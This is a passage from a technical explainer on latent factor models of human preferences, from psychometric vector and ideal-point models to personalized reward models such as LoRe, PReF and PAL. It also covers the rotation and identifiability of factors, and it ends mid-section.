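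In general, the analyst approximates the table with a few shared dimensions and a set of weights for each person, combined in the same weighted sum $w_p \cdot f(x)$ as in any latent basis. Like the model of instant-noodle sales, this takes far fewer numbers than the full table, so it can work even if each rater has judged only a few of the answers. Dimensions from real data rarely match single attributes this neatly, because other sets of axes fit the same table equally well.

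### The vector model

The psychologists Ledyard Tucker and Patrick Slater both gave this kind of model a geometric form in 1960. Each option is a point, and each person is an arrow from the origin. The further an option lies in the direction of the arrow, the more the person likes it. Two people rank the options in the same order if their arrows point the same way, and in reverse order if their arrows point in opposite directions. J. Douglas Carroll of Bell Laboratories later developed a version called MDPREF.

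*Multidimensional Preference Analysis of Cars Data*, a worked example from the manual of the SAS statistics software, applies MDPREF to 17 cars that 25 judges rated from 0 to 9 in 1980. The Volvo had the highest average, 7.0. Twenty judges gave it at least a 7, but the other five gave it 0 or 1, and four of those five gave the Lincoln Continental a 9. This minority is not visible in the average, but MDPREF can represent it because each judge has a separate arrow in the model. Two dimensions account for 67 percent of the variance in the ratings.

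A judge may use the scale unevenly, so that the step from 8 to 9 means more than the step from 4 to 5. In the example, the software therefore stretches or compresses each judge's scale, without changing the order of the cars, until two dimensions fit as well as possible. This raises the share of variance explained to 83 percent. The higher figure isn't extra evidence that two dimensions are enough, because the software chose the new scales to make two dimensions fit.

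*Multidimensional Scaling* (Carroll and Arabie, 1980) distinguishes internal from external analyses. An internal analysis estimates the positions of the options and the people together, as in the car example. An external analysis takes the options' positions as given and estimates only the people's positions. Conjoint analysis is external in this sense because the analyst already knows each option's attributes.

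### Wanting a certain amount

In the vector model, someone who likes length always prefers a longer answer. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed an alternative, the ideal-point model, in which each person has a favorite position and prefers options closer to it. Suppose a rater's ideal length is 200 words and the answers have 100, 250 and 600 words. Their distances from the ideal are 100, 50 and 400 words, so the rater prefers the 250-word answer. A vector model with length as its only dimension could rank the shortest or the longest answer first, but never the middle one.

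The two models are closely related. If $L$ is the length and $a$ the ideal length, then

$$-(L-a)^2 = 2aL - L^2 - a^2$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in comparisons, leaving a weighted sum of length and squared length. The weight on length, $2a$, differs between people, while the weight on squared length is −1 for everyone. An ideal-point model is therefore a vector model with one extra dimension that has the same weight for everyone.

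The choice between the models matters most for options outside the range of the data. If raters compared answers of 50 to 150 words and usually preferred the longer one, a vector model would score a 3,000-word answer even higher. An ideal-point model would lower the score once answers passed some ideal length, but if no rater saw an answer that was too long, the estimate of that length would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

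### Factors behind purchases

Shoppers don't rate every brand. They buy one and leave the others on the shelf, so the table of utilities is hidden. The marketing researcher Terry Elrod and the economist Michael Keane dealt with this in 1995 with a factor-analytic probit model, which they fitted to households' repeated purchases. In a model of this type, household $i$'s utility for brand $j$ on shopping trip $t$ is

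$$u_{ijt} = m_j + \sum_k \lambda_{jk} z_{ik} + h_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $m_j$ is the brand's average appeal, $z_{ik}$ is the household's position on factor $k$, and $\lambda_{jk}$ is the brand's loading on that factor. The term $h_{ij}$ is a lasting taste for this brand alone, and $e_{ijt}$ is noise that changes from trip to trip. The household buys the brand with the highest utility.

Repeated purchases make it possible to estimate the factors. If households that often buy one brand also tend to buy another, the model gives the two brands similar loadings. With two factors, the model describes the variances and covariances of tastes for 20 brands using 60 numbers (40 loadings and 20 variances for brand-specific tastes), instead of the 210 needed without factors.

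The loadings also reduce the simple logit's problem with near-copies. A new brand with almost the same loadings as an existing one appeals to the same households, so the model predicts that the new brand will take more of its sales from that brand than from the others.

### How many factors to keep

Adding factors always improves the fit, so the analyst needs another way to decide how many to keep. In the car example, each component's eigenvalue measures how much variance it accounts for, with the variance of one judge's ratings counting as 1. The five largest eigenvalues are 10.9, 5.9, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2. The example keeps two components because a plot of the eigenvalues drops steeply after the second and then levels off. A popular rule of thumb is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which would give five.

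Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those of random data of the same size. Random ratings also produce some large components, especially when there are few options and many judges. For 25 judges and 17 cars, the first three random eigenvalues are roughly 4.4, 3.6 and 3.0. The first two real components exceed these values and the third doesn't, so parallel analysis also favors two. The rule of thumb would have added three components weaker than those from random ratings.

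Researchers can also choose the number of factors by hiding some choices, fitting models with different numbers of factors to the rest, and keeping the model that best predicts the hidden choices. This method works for any kind of choice data, so builders of reward models often use it. It finds the number of factors that the data can support, which may be smaller than the number of things people care about. More data can make a weak factor worth including. The result can also depend on whether the test uses new choices by the same people or choices by new people, whose weights the model must estimate from a few examples.

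### LoRe

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, replace the table's columns with a function of the text, because a chatbot can write far too many answers to give each its own column. Their method has five steps:

1. A pretrained reward model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding $e$, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A matrix $A$ converts the embedding into $B$ basis rewards, $R = Ae$, which all raters share.
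3. Each rater $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$ that are never negative and sum to one. The answer's score for that rater is $w_i \cdot R$.
4. The computer adjusts $A$ and all the weights together to minimize the usual reward-model loss, averaged so that every rater counts equally.
5. For a new rater, $A$ stays fixed and the computer estimates only the weights.

The last step is an external analysis in Carroll and Arabie's sense. Bose and colleagues chose the number of basis rewards by trying values from 2 to 50 and keeping the one that best predicted held-out choices.

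The restrictions on the weights limit which disagreements the model can represent. With a single basis reward, rater $i$'s preference between two answers is

$$r_i(y_1) - r_i(y_2) = w_i\,\big[R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big]$$

If $w_i$ can't be negative, this difference never has opposite signs for two raters, so no rater can dislike what another likes. Since each rater's weights must also sum to one, $w_i$ is 1 for every rater and the method becomes an ordinary pooled reward model.

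Two basis rewards are enough for the four raters in the table. One can equal Rater 1's row and the other Rater 4's. Rater 2 then has weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and Rater 3 has 0.25 and 0.75. The raters differ only in how much they like warmth, yet the method needs two basis rewards, one that favors warmth and one that penalizes it. In general, $B$ basis rewards let people differ in $B-1$ independent ways, so the number of basis rewards isn't a count of attributes.

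A fifth rater who dislikes warmth twice as much as Rater 4 would lie outside the range of these two basis rewards, and the model's closest fit would be Rater 4's preferences. Andrews and colleagues found that latent class models compress individual estimates in the same way. LoRe, however, can learn more extreme basis rewards if enough raters need them.

On PRISM, where each rater contributed only about four training examples, LoRe predicted new raters' choices with 71.0 percent accuracy, compared with 61.0 percent for a pooled model. LoRe showed no such advantage in a later re-test with a different language model. On Reddit summaries judged by real raters, LoRe's accuracy for new raters was 66.7 percent and the pooled model's was 64.3 percent.

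The gap was wider for simulated raters with very diverse preferences, at 93.3 and 86.4 percent. This test favors LoRe because each simulated rater was a mixture of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that summed to one. LoRe assumes that real people's preferences have the same structure, which the simulation can't confirm.

### PReF

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also models each rater's reward as a weighted sum of shared basis rewards, but lets the weights take any value. A rater who dislikes warmth can have a negative weight on it. Raters can therefore disagree even with one basis reward, but only completely, since two raters whose weights have opposite signs would prefer opposite responses in every pair.

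Estimating the weights and the basis rewards together is difficult, because the best value of each depends on the other and the computer can get stuck in a poor solution. Their method, PReF, therefore starts from an SVD:

1. Build a table with a row for each rater, a column for each pair of answers, and the rater's choice in each cell.
2. Use SVD to approximate the table with a few dimensions, which gives starting values for the raters' weights and for each pair's difference in basis rewards.
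3. Train a network to predict these differences from the text.
4. Adjust the network and the weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

When Shenfeld and colleagues replaced the SVD with random starting values, the results varied much more from one training run to the next. On their version of PRISM, using more than six basis rewards barely improved held-out predictions. The eigenvalues leveled off at about the same number, so builders may be able to use psychologists' scree plot to narrow the search for how many basis rewards to use.

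PReF learns a new rater's weights by choosing questions one at a time. It measures the information gathered so far with nearly the same matrix as a D-efficient conjoint design, the sum of $p(1-p)\,dd^{\top}$ over the pairs already asked, where $d$ now lists differences in basis rewards. It then looks for a pair that differs in the direction where the matrix contains the least information. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Conjoint analysts have to guess people's part-worths before the survey, whereas PReF can update its estimate after each answer.

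The SVD needs several raters to judge the same pairs, which few datasets offer. PRISM has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair in the role of 50 different participants. The dimensions PReF found there describe disagreements that GPT-4o simulated, which may be simpler than real ones.

In another test of PReF, which used basis rewards learned from simulated raters, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices to reveal their preferences and then compared 15 personalized answers with GPT-4o's default answers. The personalized answers won 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 57 to 77. But they were all revised versions of the default answers, selected from a large pool, so revision alone may explain some of the advantage. A fairer comparison would have used the answer from the same pool that best suited the average person.

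### PAL

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, bring Coombs's ideal points to reward models. They assume a few shared prototypes $p_k$ and place each rater's ideal point somewhere between them:

$$a_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad r_i(x) = -\lVert f(x) - f(a_i) \rVert^2$$

The weights are again non-negative and sum to one. The network $f$ maps embeddings into a space where distance should correspond to dislike. Training starts from random prototypes and weights, then adjusts them and the network together. For a new rater, only the weights change.

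This is the first of two versions. In the second, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so a rater can want a joke in one conversation and a plain fact in another. The second version also replaces distance with the product of the ideal point and the answer's position, which makes it a vector model despite its name. Bose and colleagues point out that it is a special case of LoRe.

Learned features also make the two kinds of model less distinct. By the same algebra as for length, a distance in $d$ learned dimensions equals a weighted sum of $d+1$ learned features, so a vector model can represent a preference for answers of about 200 words if its network learns a suitable extra feature. The ideal-point form may still help when data are scarce, because the model doesn't have to learn that people can have too much of something.

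Chen and colleagues add that many preference datasets contain little disagreement to learn from, because their raters followed strict written criteria. A factor model can't recover differences in raters' preferences if the criteria kept those differences out of their choices.

### Variational reward factorization

LoRe and PReF give each rater a single list of weights, with no indication of how reliable it is, whether the rater has three recorded choices or 300. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each rater by a normal distribution with a mean and a spread.

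A small network turns each of the rater's choices into its own position $\mu_n$ and spread $\sigma_n$. The method then combines them, giving more weight to choices with a small spread:

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_n \mu_n/\sigma_n^2}{\sum_n 1/\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_n 1/\sigma_n^2}$$

If one choice puts the rater at 1.0 with a spread of 0.5 and another at 3.0 with a spread of 1.0, the combined position is 1.4 with a spread of 0.45. Each basis reward also has a position and a spread in the same space, and those closer to the rater get more weight. The weights are again positive and sum to one. Computing a new rater's weights takes one pass through the network, which lasts 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that have to fit the weights.

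Lee and colleagues intend the spread to capture both scarce data and inconsistent preferences, but the formula for combining choices accounts only for scarcity. Two choices that put a rater at −3 and +3 give the same combined spread as two that both put the rater at 0, if the individual spreads are the same. Any extra uncertainty about an inconsistent rater has to come from those individual spreads, which the network estimates from each choice in isolation.

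The method also makes cautious predictions when the basis rewards disagree about a pair. Suppose one of them favors the first answer by 3, another favors the second by 1, and the rater weights them equally. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a 73 percent chance of choosing the first answer. The variance of the two differences is 4, and the method reduces the difference to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi \cdot 4/8}} = 0.62$$

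which lowers the chance to 65 percent. This adjustment doesn't depend on how well the model knows the rater. It applies equally to someone whose thousands of choices show beyond doubt that they value both considerations equally.

On PRISM, the method averaged 61.8 percent accuracy across old and new raters, compared with 60.1 percent for a pooled model. Its predicted probabilities were also closer to the observed frequencies, with the average error falling from 0.084 to 0.027. Accuracy rose from 60.9 to 62.9 percent for one group of Reddit raters, and from 90.4 to 95.3 percent for the most diverse simulated raters, which were built from ten reward models as in Bose and colleagues' test.

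Lee and colleagues tried between 4 and 20 basis rewards. Eight worked best for the simulated and Reddit raters, and 12 for PRISM. The simulation has ten underlying reward models, some of which probably resemble each other, so choosing the number of basis rewards by held-out fit came close to the right number.

### Principal components without people

All these methods require a record of who made each choice. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to do without it. To build their Decomposed Reward Models, they start from 550,000 comparisons, some judged by people and others by GPT models. For each comparison, they subtract the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one to get a difference $z$.

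Luo and colleagues then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Each direction becomes a "head" that scores answers by how far they lie along it. PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so they also include the opposite of each head. To adapt to a new user, they measure how well each head predicts a few of the user's choices and give larger weights to the heads that predict best. The weights are positive, but the model can still represent dislikes because every head has an opposite.

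The table used in this analysis has a row for each comparison and no information about people, so its components, unlike warmth for the four raters, can't be dimensions on which people differ.

They don't depend much on people's choices either. PCA works from the products $zz^{\top}$, averaged over all comparisons. If the rater had chosen the other answer, $z$ would become $-z$, and

$$(-z)(-z)^{\top} = zz^{\top}$$

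Reversing any choice leaves this average unchanged. Standard PCA software first subtracts the mean difference $m$ from every $z$, and the choices affect the result only through this step. The components therefore mainly describe how the answers in a pair differ, regardless of which one people preferred.

Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by 10 units in length and 1 unit in correctness, and people choose the longer answer half the time and the correct one 80 percent of the time. The first component from PCA would be length, with about 99 percent of the variance, although length has no effect on the choices. Subtracting the mean lowers the variance of correctness from 1 to 0.64 because people consistently favor correctness.

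### Checking the derivation

Luo and colleagues justify PCA with an argument that preference learning also leads to its components. They start from a reward $w \cdot z$ and maximize the average of $\log \sigma(w \cdot z)$ minus a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. At the maximum the gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(w \cdot z))\,z\big] - 2\lambda w = 0$$

For small $w \cdot z$, they replace $1-\sigma(w \cdot z)$ with $\tfrac12 + c\,(w \cdot z)$, where $c$ is a constant whose value they don't give. They also assume that the differences have a mean of zero, so the $\tfrac12$ drops out. With $\Sigma$ for the average of $zz^{\top}$, this leaves

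$$\Sigma w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\, w$$

This equation defines the principal components, with $2\lambda/c$ as the eigenvalue. But the logistic function has slope $\tfrac14$ at zero, so $c$ is $-\tfrac14$ and the eigenvalue would have to be $-8\lambda$. An eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is a variance and can't be negative, so the only solution is $w = 0$, a reward model that gives every answer the same score.

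That result makes sense. The mean of $z$ shows how chosen answers differ from rejected ones on average, and setting it to zero removes the main signal that a linear reward model learns from. If we keep the mean $m$, the same approximation gives

$$w = 2\,(\Sigma + 8\lambda I)^{-1} m$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The reward now starts from the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, and gives less weight to directions in which the differences vary a lot. In the example with length and correctness, it puts all its weight on correctness.

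Luo and colleagues fix the length of $w$ at 1 at the start of their argument, but their conclusion still doesn't follow. Under this constraint, every principal component satisfies the condition for a maximum or minimum. With a mean of zero, however, the approximate objective is a constant minus $\tfrac18 w^{\top}\Sigma w$, so the best component is the one with the least variance, not the most. Luo and colleagues describe the connection to PCA as approximate, but the sign error reverses it.

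### What the heads can still do

The method could still work without a valid derivation if the directions in which answers differ happen to include some that people care about. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 heads on embeddings from two existing reward models, one with two billion parameters and one with eight billion. The table compares the best head for each kind of question with a single head trained in the usual way on the same data.

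| Accuracy on | Trained head, 2B | Best of 100, 2B | Trained head, 8B | Best of 100, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 0.733 | 0.735 | 0.862 | 0.869 |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.719 | 0.899 |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.838 | 0.912 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Scientific rigor | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.964 |
| Humor | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.893 | 0.952 |

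The comparison is uneven because the trained head is the same in every row, while Luo and colleagues used the test questions to pick the best of the 100 heads separately for each row. Some categories have only about 80 questions, and if all 100 heads guessed at random on that many, the best would still get about 64 percent right.

Chance can't explain a score of 0.964 on humor or 0.798 on user-friendliness, so the embeddings contain directions that match these qualities. Smaller gains, like the one from 0.838 to 0.912 on storytelling, could come largely from choosing the highest scorer after seeing the test results.

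The head with the most variance had the highest overall accuracy of the 100, and Luo and colleagues take this as support for the link between PCA and preference learning. A simpler explanation is that the embeddings came from reward models already trained on human preferences. Answers probably differ most along the direction these models use to score them, so PCA would recover a direction learned in that earlier training.

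The adaptation tests are more informative because the method chose its weights from a few examples instead of the whole test set. For the 2B model, adapting with five examples per category raised accuracy on the five categories from user-friendliness to humor to 0.900, from 0.714 for the trained head. However, 100 random heads adapted with the same examples reached 0.848, so most of the gain came from adaptation itself, which the trained head did not receive.

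The principal components had a larger advantage over random heads when the embeddings came from an ordinary chatbot without reward-model training. Accuracy on the same five categories was 0.796 with the components, 0.630 with random heads and 0.746 with a trained head. Luo and colleagues report a 26 percent gain over the trained head on these categories and a 7.8 percent gain on RewardBench, but those figures match the gains over random heads. The gains over the trained head were about 7 and 9 percent, respectively.

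The components are useful directions for a model that has a few labeled examples to choose among them. One could test whether people's choices contributed anything to the directions by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers across all 550,000 comparisons and running PCA again. Algebraically, the resulting heads should be nearly the same, apart from any effect of subtracting the mean.

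## Rotating the factors and giving them names

Analysts can rotate a factor model's axes without changing its predictions, so the same model can describe the same person in ways that sound quite different. The names analysts give the axes don't mean much unless they have a reason to prefer that set of axes.

### Why predictions can't fix the axes

Let $V$ be a table with one row per answer and one column per dimension, and let $w$ be a rater's weights, so that $Vw$ lists the rater's utilities. Take any square matrix $R$ that has an inverse, and replace $V$ with $VR$ and $w$ with $R^{-1}w$. Then

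$$(VR)(R^{-1}w) = V(RR^{-1})w = Vw$$

Every utility and predicted choice stays the same after the rotation. Collecting more choices doesn't help distinguish the rotated model from the original, because both give any dataset the same probability.

Suppose Rater A gives correctness a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1. We can replace these dimensions with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$ to keep the scale the same, and call them "general quality" and "accuracy over warmth". The weights become $(2+1)/\sqrt2 = 2.12$ and $(2-1)/\sqrt2 = 0.71$. A correct, plain answer scores 1 on correctness and 0 on warmth, so it scores 0.71 on each new dimension. Its utility is $2.12 \times 0.71 + 0.71 \times 0.71 = 2$, the same as on the original dimensions.

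The table adds Rater B, who dislikes warmth.

| | Correctness | Warmth | General quality | Accuracy over warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Rater B | 2 | −1 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

On the original axes, the two raters agree about correctness but want opposite things on warmth. On the new axes, both raters like both dimensions, but to different degrees. They still disagree about the same pairs of answers, so whether a dimension divides people depends on the choice of axes.

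Singular value decomposition does not avoid this problem. It found correctness and warmth in the scores of four raters, but that result depended on who the raters were. If we keep only Raters 1 and 2, who both like warmth, the main pattern becomes 0.79 times correctness plus 0.62 times warmth, which is close to general quality. This pattern accounts for 98 percent of the sum of squared scores. *Factor Analysis* (2004) similarly notes that components are combinations of the measured variables the analyst included, so a different set of variables gives different components.

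LoRe's restrictions on raters' weights don't determine a unique set of axes either. Its two basis rewards for the four raters could equal the scores of Raters 1 and 4, or they could count warmth one and a half times as much in each direction. In the second case, Rater 1's weights would be 0.83 and 0.17 instead of 1 and 0, and every prediction would stay the same.

Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, apply the same argument to logistic and other factor models and count the conditions needed to determine $R$. With $K$ dimensions, $R$ contains $K^2$ free numbers, so the analyst has to impose at least $K^2$ conditions. The six basis rewards that PReF needed on PRISM would require 36 conditions.

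### Rules for choosing a rotation

Thurstone proposed choosing the axes that make the table of loadings simplest. A test of arithmetic probably doesn't draw on every mental ability, so with the right axes many loadings should be close to zero. He called this pattern simple structure. According to Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Thurstone's basic requirement was that every test have a zero loading on at least one factor. Further rules make the solution more stable. For example, for any pair of factors, few tests should have sizeable loadings on both.

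Thurstone also plotted the loadings on each pair of factors. If the structure is simple, most points lie near the origin or along two lines through it, and the analyst can rotate the axes to match the lines. If the points fill a circle evenly, no position of the axes is convincing.

Rotation by hand could take months, but it let analysts use what they knew about the tests. Henry Kaiser's varimax method of 1958 made it automatic. If $\lambda_{jk}$ is the loading of item $j$ on factor $k$ and there are $p$ items, varimax looks for the rotation that maximizes

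$$v = \sum_k \left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_j \lambda_{jk}^4 - \Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_j \lambda_{jk}^2\Big)^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor. It is large when a few loadings are large and the rest are near zero.

Suppose a survey has four questions, two about errors with loadings of (1, 0) and two about friendliness with loadings of (0, 1). Each factor has two squared loadings of 1 and two of 0, which have a variance of 0.25, so $v$, the sum of the two variances, is 0.5. If we replace the factors with their scaled sum and difference, every squared loading is 0.5 and $v$ is zero. Varimax maximizes $v$, so it selects the original axes.

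Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated. Thurstone saw no more need for this in mental traits than in height and weight. Tastes don't need to be uncorrelated either, since people who care most about accuracy may also care less about warmth. Oblique rotations let the factors correlate. They aren't strictly rotations, because the axes no longer meet at right angles, but the proof above also covers them. Letting the factors correlate usually allows a simpler table of loadings. Early computer programs for oblique rotation tended to push the factors together until their correlation approached 1. Robert Jennrich and Paul Sampson solved this only in 1966, after varimax had become the standard.

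Analysts can also fix the axes by deciding in advance that certain loadings are zero. With two correlated factors, they must set the scale of each factor and fix one loading on each at zero, which makes four conditions. A reward-model builder could partly name two latent dimensions this way, by requiring that one give equal scores to two answers that differ only in correctness, and that the other give equal scores to two answers that differ only in warmth.

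### Two collections of boxes

Thurstone tested his rules on boxes, whose true dimensions are known. In the version Browne describes, Thurstone calculated 26 measurements for each of 30 imaginary boxes from their three dimensions. He then extracted three factors, rotated them by hand and recovered the dimensions.

Armstrong's *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (1967) used boxes to make the opposite point. Its fictional analyst, Tom Swift, takes 11 measurements of each of 63 solid metal boxes. Five of them (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) determine the other six, such as volume and weight. Swift runs a principal component analysis, keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1, applies an orthogonal rotation, and names each component after the measurements with loadings above 0.70. The resulting components, "compactness", "intensity" and "shortness", together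 account for 90.7 percent of the variance, but "compactness" mixes thickness with width, and "intensity" mixes density with cost.

Armstrong concluded that an analyst with no prior theory cannot tell whether such factors are right. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's methods instead. They first reproduced Swift's results, using correlations that Ledyard Tucker had generated from Armstrong's description. They then used factor analysis proper, which separates what the measurements share from what is specific to each. A plot of the eigenvalues and a parallel analysis both pointed to four factors, which they rotated obliquely. The table shows some of the loadings.

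| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 1.06 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Width | 0.03 | 1.02 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Length | −0.05 | −0.08 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Cross-sectional area | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Density | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Cost per pound | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.75 |

The factors are now easy to recognize as thickness, width, length, and a mixture of density and cost. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) Cross-sectional area, which is width times length in these data, loads only on those two factors.

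Most of the improvement came from keeping a fourth factor. With four principal components and varimax rotation, thickness, width and length already loaded on separate components, at 0.96, 0.89 and 0.99. The oblique rotation mainly reduced the other loadings, for instance cutting width's loading on the thickness factor from 0.38 to 0.03. Armstrong had generated the boxes so that none was thicker than it was wide, which makes thickness and width correlate at about 0.6. An orthogonal rotation can't represent that correlation.

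Neither analysis separated density from cost per pound. Armstrong counted this as a failure, but no factor analysis could have found a separate factor for cost, because a factor is something that several measurements share and only one measurement depended on cost.

Thurstone's success is also less impressive than it looks, because he already knew which dimensions he was looking for. Browne reports that varimax and the standard oblique method both fail on Thurstone's boxes when a computer applies them without that guidance. They fail because only three of the 26 measurements depend on a single dimension, so the table of loadings has few zeros even with the right axes. The two studies therefore differ mainly in what the analyst knew and how many factors he kept. Reward-model builders could make the problem easier by including pairs of answers that differ in only one attribute, which would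 serve the same purpose as the three single-dimension measurements.

Armstrong also warns that even when the factors look sensible, an analyst may mistake two highly correlated variables for the same thing. Surface area and volume correlated at 0.97 in his data, but a thin metal sheet can have as much surface area as a cube and far less volume. Similarly, even if longer chatbot answers tend to be more correct, a long answer can still be wrong.

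### When the data do reveal the axes

In 1956 the statisticians Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that all rotations fit equally well if people's positions on the factors follow a normal distribution. Textbooks have since taught that the choice of rotation is only a matter of convenience. Rohe and Zeng argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (preprint 2020, final version 2023) that this teaching goes too far because it depends on the positions being normally distributed.

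If two independent factors are both normal and have the same variance, a plot of people's positions is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed in 1860 that the normal distribution is the only one for which independent variables produce such a cloud. With any other distribution, the cloud has a shape that shows where the axes are. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax finds these axes, up to the order and sign of the factors, under three main conditions:

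- The cases (people or texts) are independent draws from the same population.
- The factors are independent of each other, which is stronger than being uncorrelated.
- Each factor has a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is high when most cases lie close to the mean and a few lie far away.

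A factor that is exactly zero for more than five-sixths of cases always meets the kurtosis condition. So when Thurstone looked for zeros and streaks in his plots, he was unknowingly checking whether the axes could be identified from the data. Rohe and Zeng show such streaks in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, most of which have nothing to do with any given topic, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes.

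The running example violates the kurtosis condition if the four combinations of correct or wrong and warm or plain appear in equal numbers. Measured from the average, every answer then lies at +½ or −½ on each dimension, which gives a kurtosis of 1. All the squared positions are equal, so the varimax criterion is zero. On the axes for general quality and for accuracy over warmth, the positions are 0.71, 0, 0 and −0.71, and the criterion rises to 0.125, so varimax picks the wrong axes. Conjoint analysts like balanced designs because they give precise part-worths, but balance hurts analysts who hope varimax will discover the attributes. An attribute with two levels has a kurtosis above 3 only if the rarer level appears in less than about 21 percent of answers.

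An analyst could rotate the raters' weights instead. That would work for a quality like humor if most raters are indifferent to jokes and a few strongly like or dislike them. However, a model that assumes normally distributed tastes, as most mixed logits do, excludes that pattern. The requirement that factors be independent is also hard to meet, because tastes are often correlated. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference"*, adds that the number of factors often grows with the size of the dataset, and examines when varimax still works under such growth or when the kurtosis approaches 3.

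Neural network researchers also use sparsity to choose axes, but not always the same kind. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's embeddings into features, assume that only a few features are active in any one text. This is close to the sparsity in Rohe and Zeng's newspaper articles. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) instead look for hidden variables that each affect only some of the measurements. This is closer to Thurstone's idea, and it works even if the hidden variables are normally distributed.

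Suppose correctness affects only a fact-checker's score and warmth affects only a count of friendly words, so there are two links between hidden variables and measurements. If the axes were rotated to represent general quality and a preference for accuracy over warmth, each would affect both measurements, making four links. Zheng and colleagues prove that if a representation is correct except for a rotation, the axes with the fewest links are the true ones. The proof allows two hidden variables to affect some of the same measurements, but not exactly the same set, and it assumes that their effects don't cancel out. An overall preference score alone would not be enough to identify the axes, because correctness and warmth both affect it.

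### Fixed axes don't fix people's scores

Even when the axes are settled, the data may not determine each person's position on them, a problem psychologists call factor-score indeterminacy. Edwin Wilson raised it when he reviewed Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence, and Louis Guttman worked it out for correlated factors in 1955. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, traces it to a shortage of information. A model with $m$ factors and $p$ questions has $m+p$ unknowns per person, a score for each factor and a noise term for each question, but only $p$ answers to determine them.

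To see how bad this can be, let $z$ be people's taste for warmth, with a variance of 1, and split it into two parts:

$$z = \hat z + r$$

Here $\hat z$ is the best prediction from people's answers and $r$ is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with every answer. If $\hat z$ has variance $\rho^2$, then $r$ has variance $1-\rho^2$. Flipping the sign of the remainder gives $z' = \hat z - r$. These scores have the same variance as $z$ and the same correlation with every answer, so they fit the model just as well. The correlation between $z$ and $z'$ is $\rho^2 - (1-\rho^2) = 2\rho^2 - 1$.

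If all $p$ questions have the same loading $\lambda$, then

$$\rho^2 = \frac{p\lambda^2}{1+(p-1)\lambda^2}$$

With three questions and loadings of 0.5, $\rho^2$ is 0.5, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is zero. Both sets fit the data perfectly, yet people's scores in one don't help predict their scores in the other. With 30 questions the correlation is 0.82, and with 300 it is 0.98.

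Peeters shows that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of questions per person grows without limit, but adding more people doesn't help. The statistician David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that the indeterminacy is just ordinary uncertainty about people's scores, which analysts can report as such. Peeters doesn't think reporting it resolves the problem, but either view supports asking each person more questions. If the factors are normally distributed, though, extra questions don't reveal how to rotate the axes.

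For personalized reward models, the number of comparisons per rater corresponds to the number of questions. Even if a dimension clearly measured warmth, it would be risky to conclude that a particular user values warmth from the handful of comparisons per rater that LoRe had on PRISM.

### Rewards with several objectives

Rotation can also be a problem with a single rater. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let a rater say that one option is better, that the two are equally good, or that they can't be compared because each is better in a different way. Options have a separate utility for each of $d$ objectives. Let $S$ be the sum of the $d$ utility differences between two options, and let $D$ be their spread, the square root of the summed squared deviations from their mean. The four possible responses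 have probabilities proportional to:

| Response | Proportional to |
|---|---|
| First option is better | $e^{S/2}$ |
| Second option is better | $e^{-S/2}$ |
| Equally good | $e^{\alpha}$ |
| Can't be compared | $e^{\gamma D + \beta}$ |

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the rater gives the last two responses, and $\gamma$ is the rater's sensitivity to conflict between objectives.

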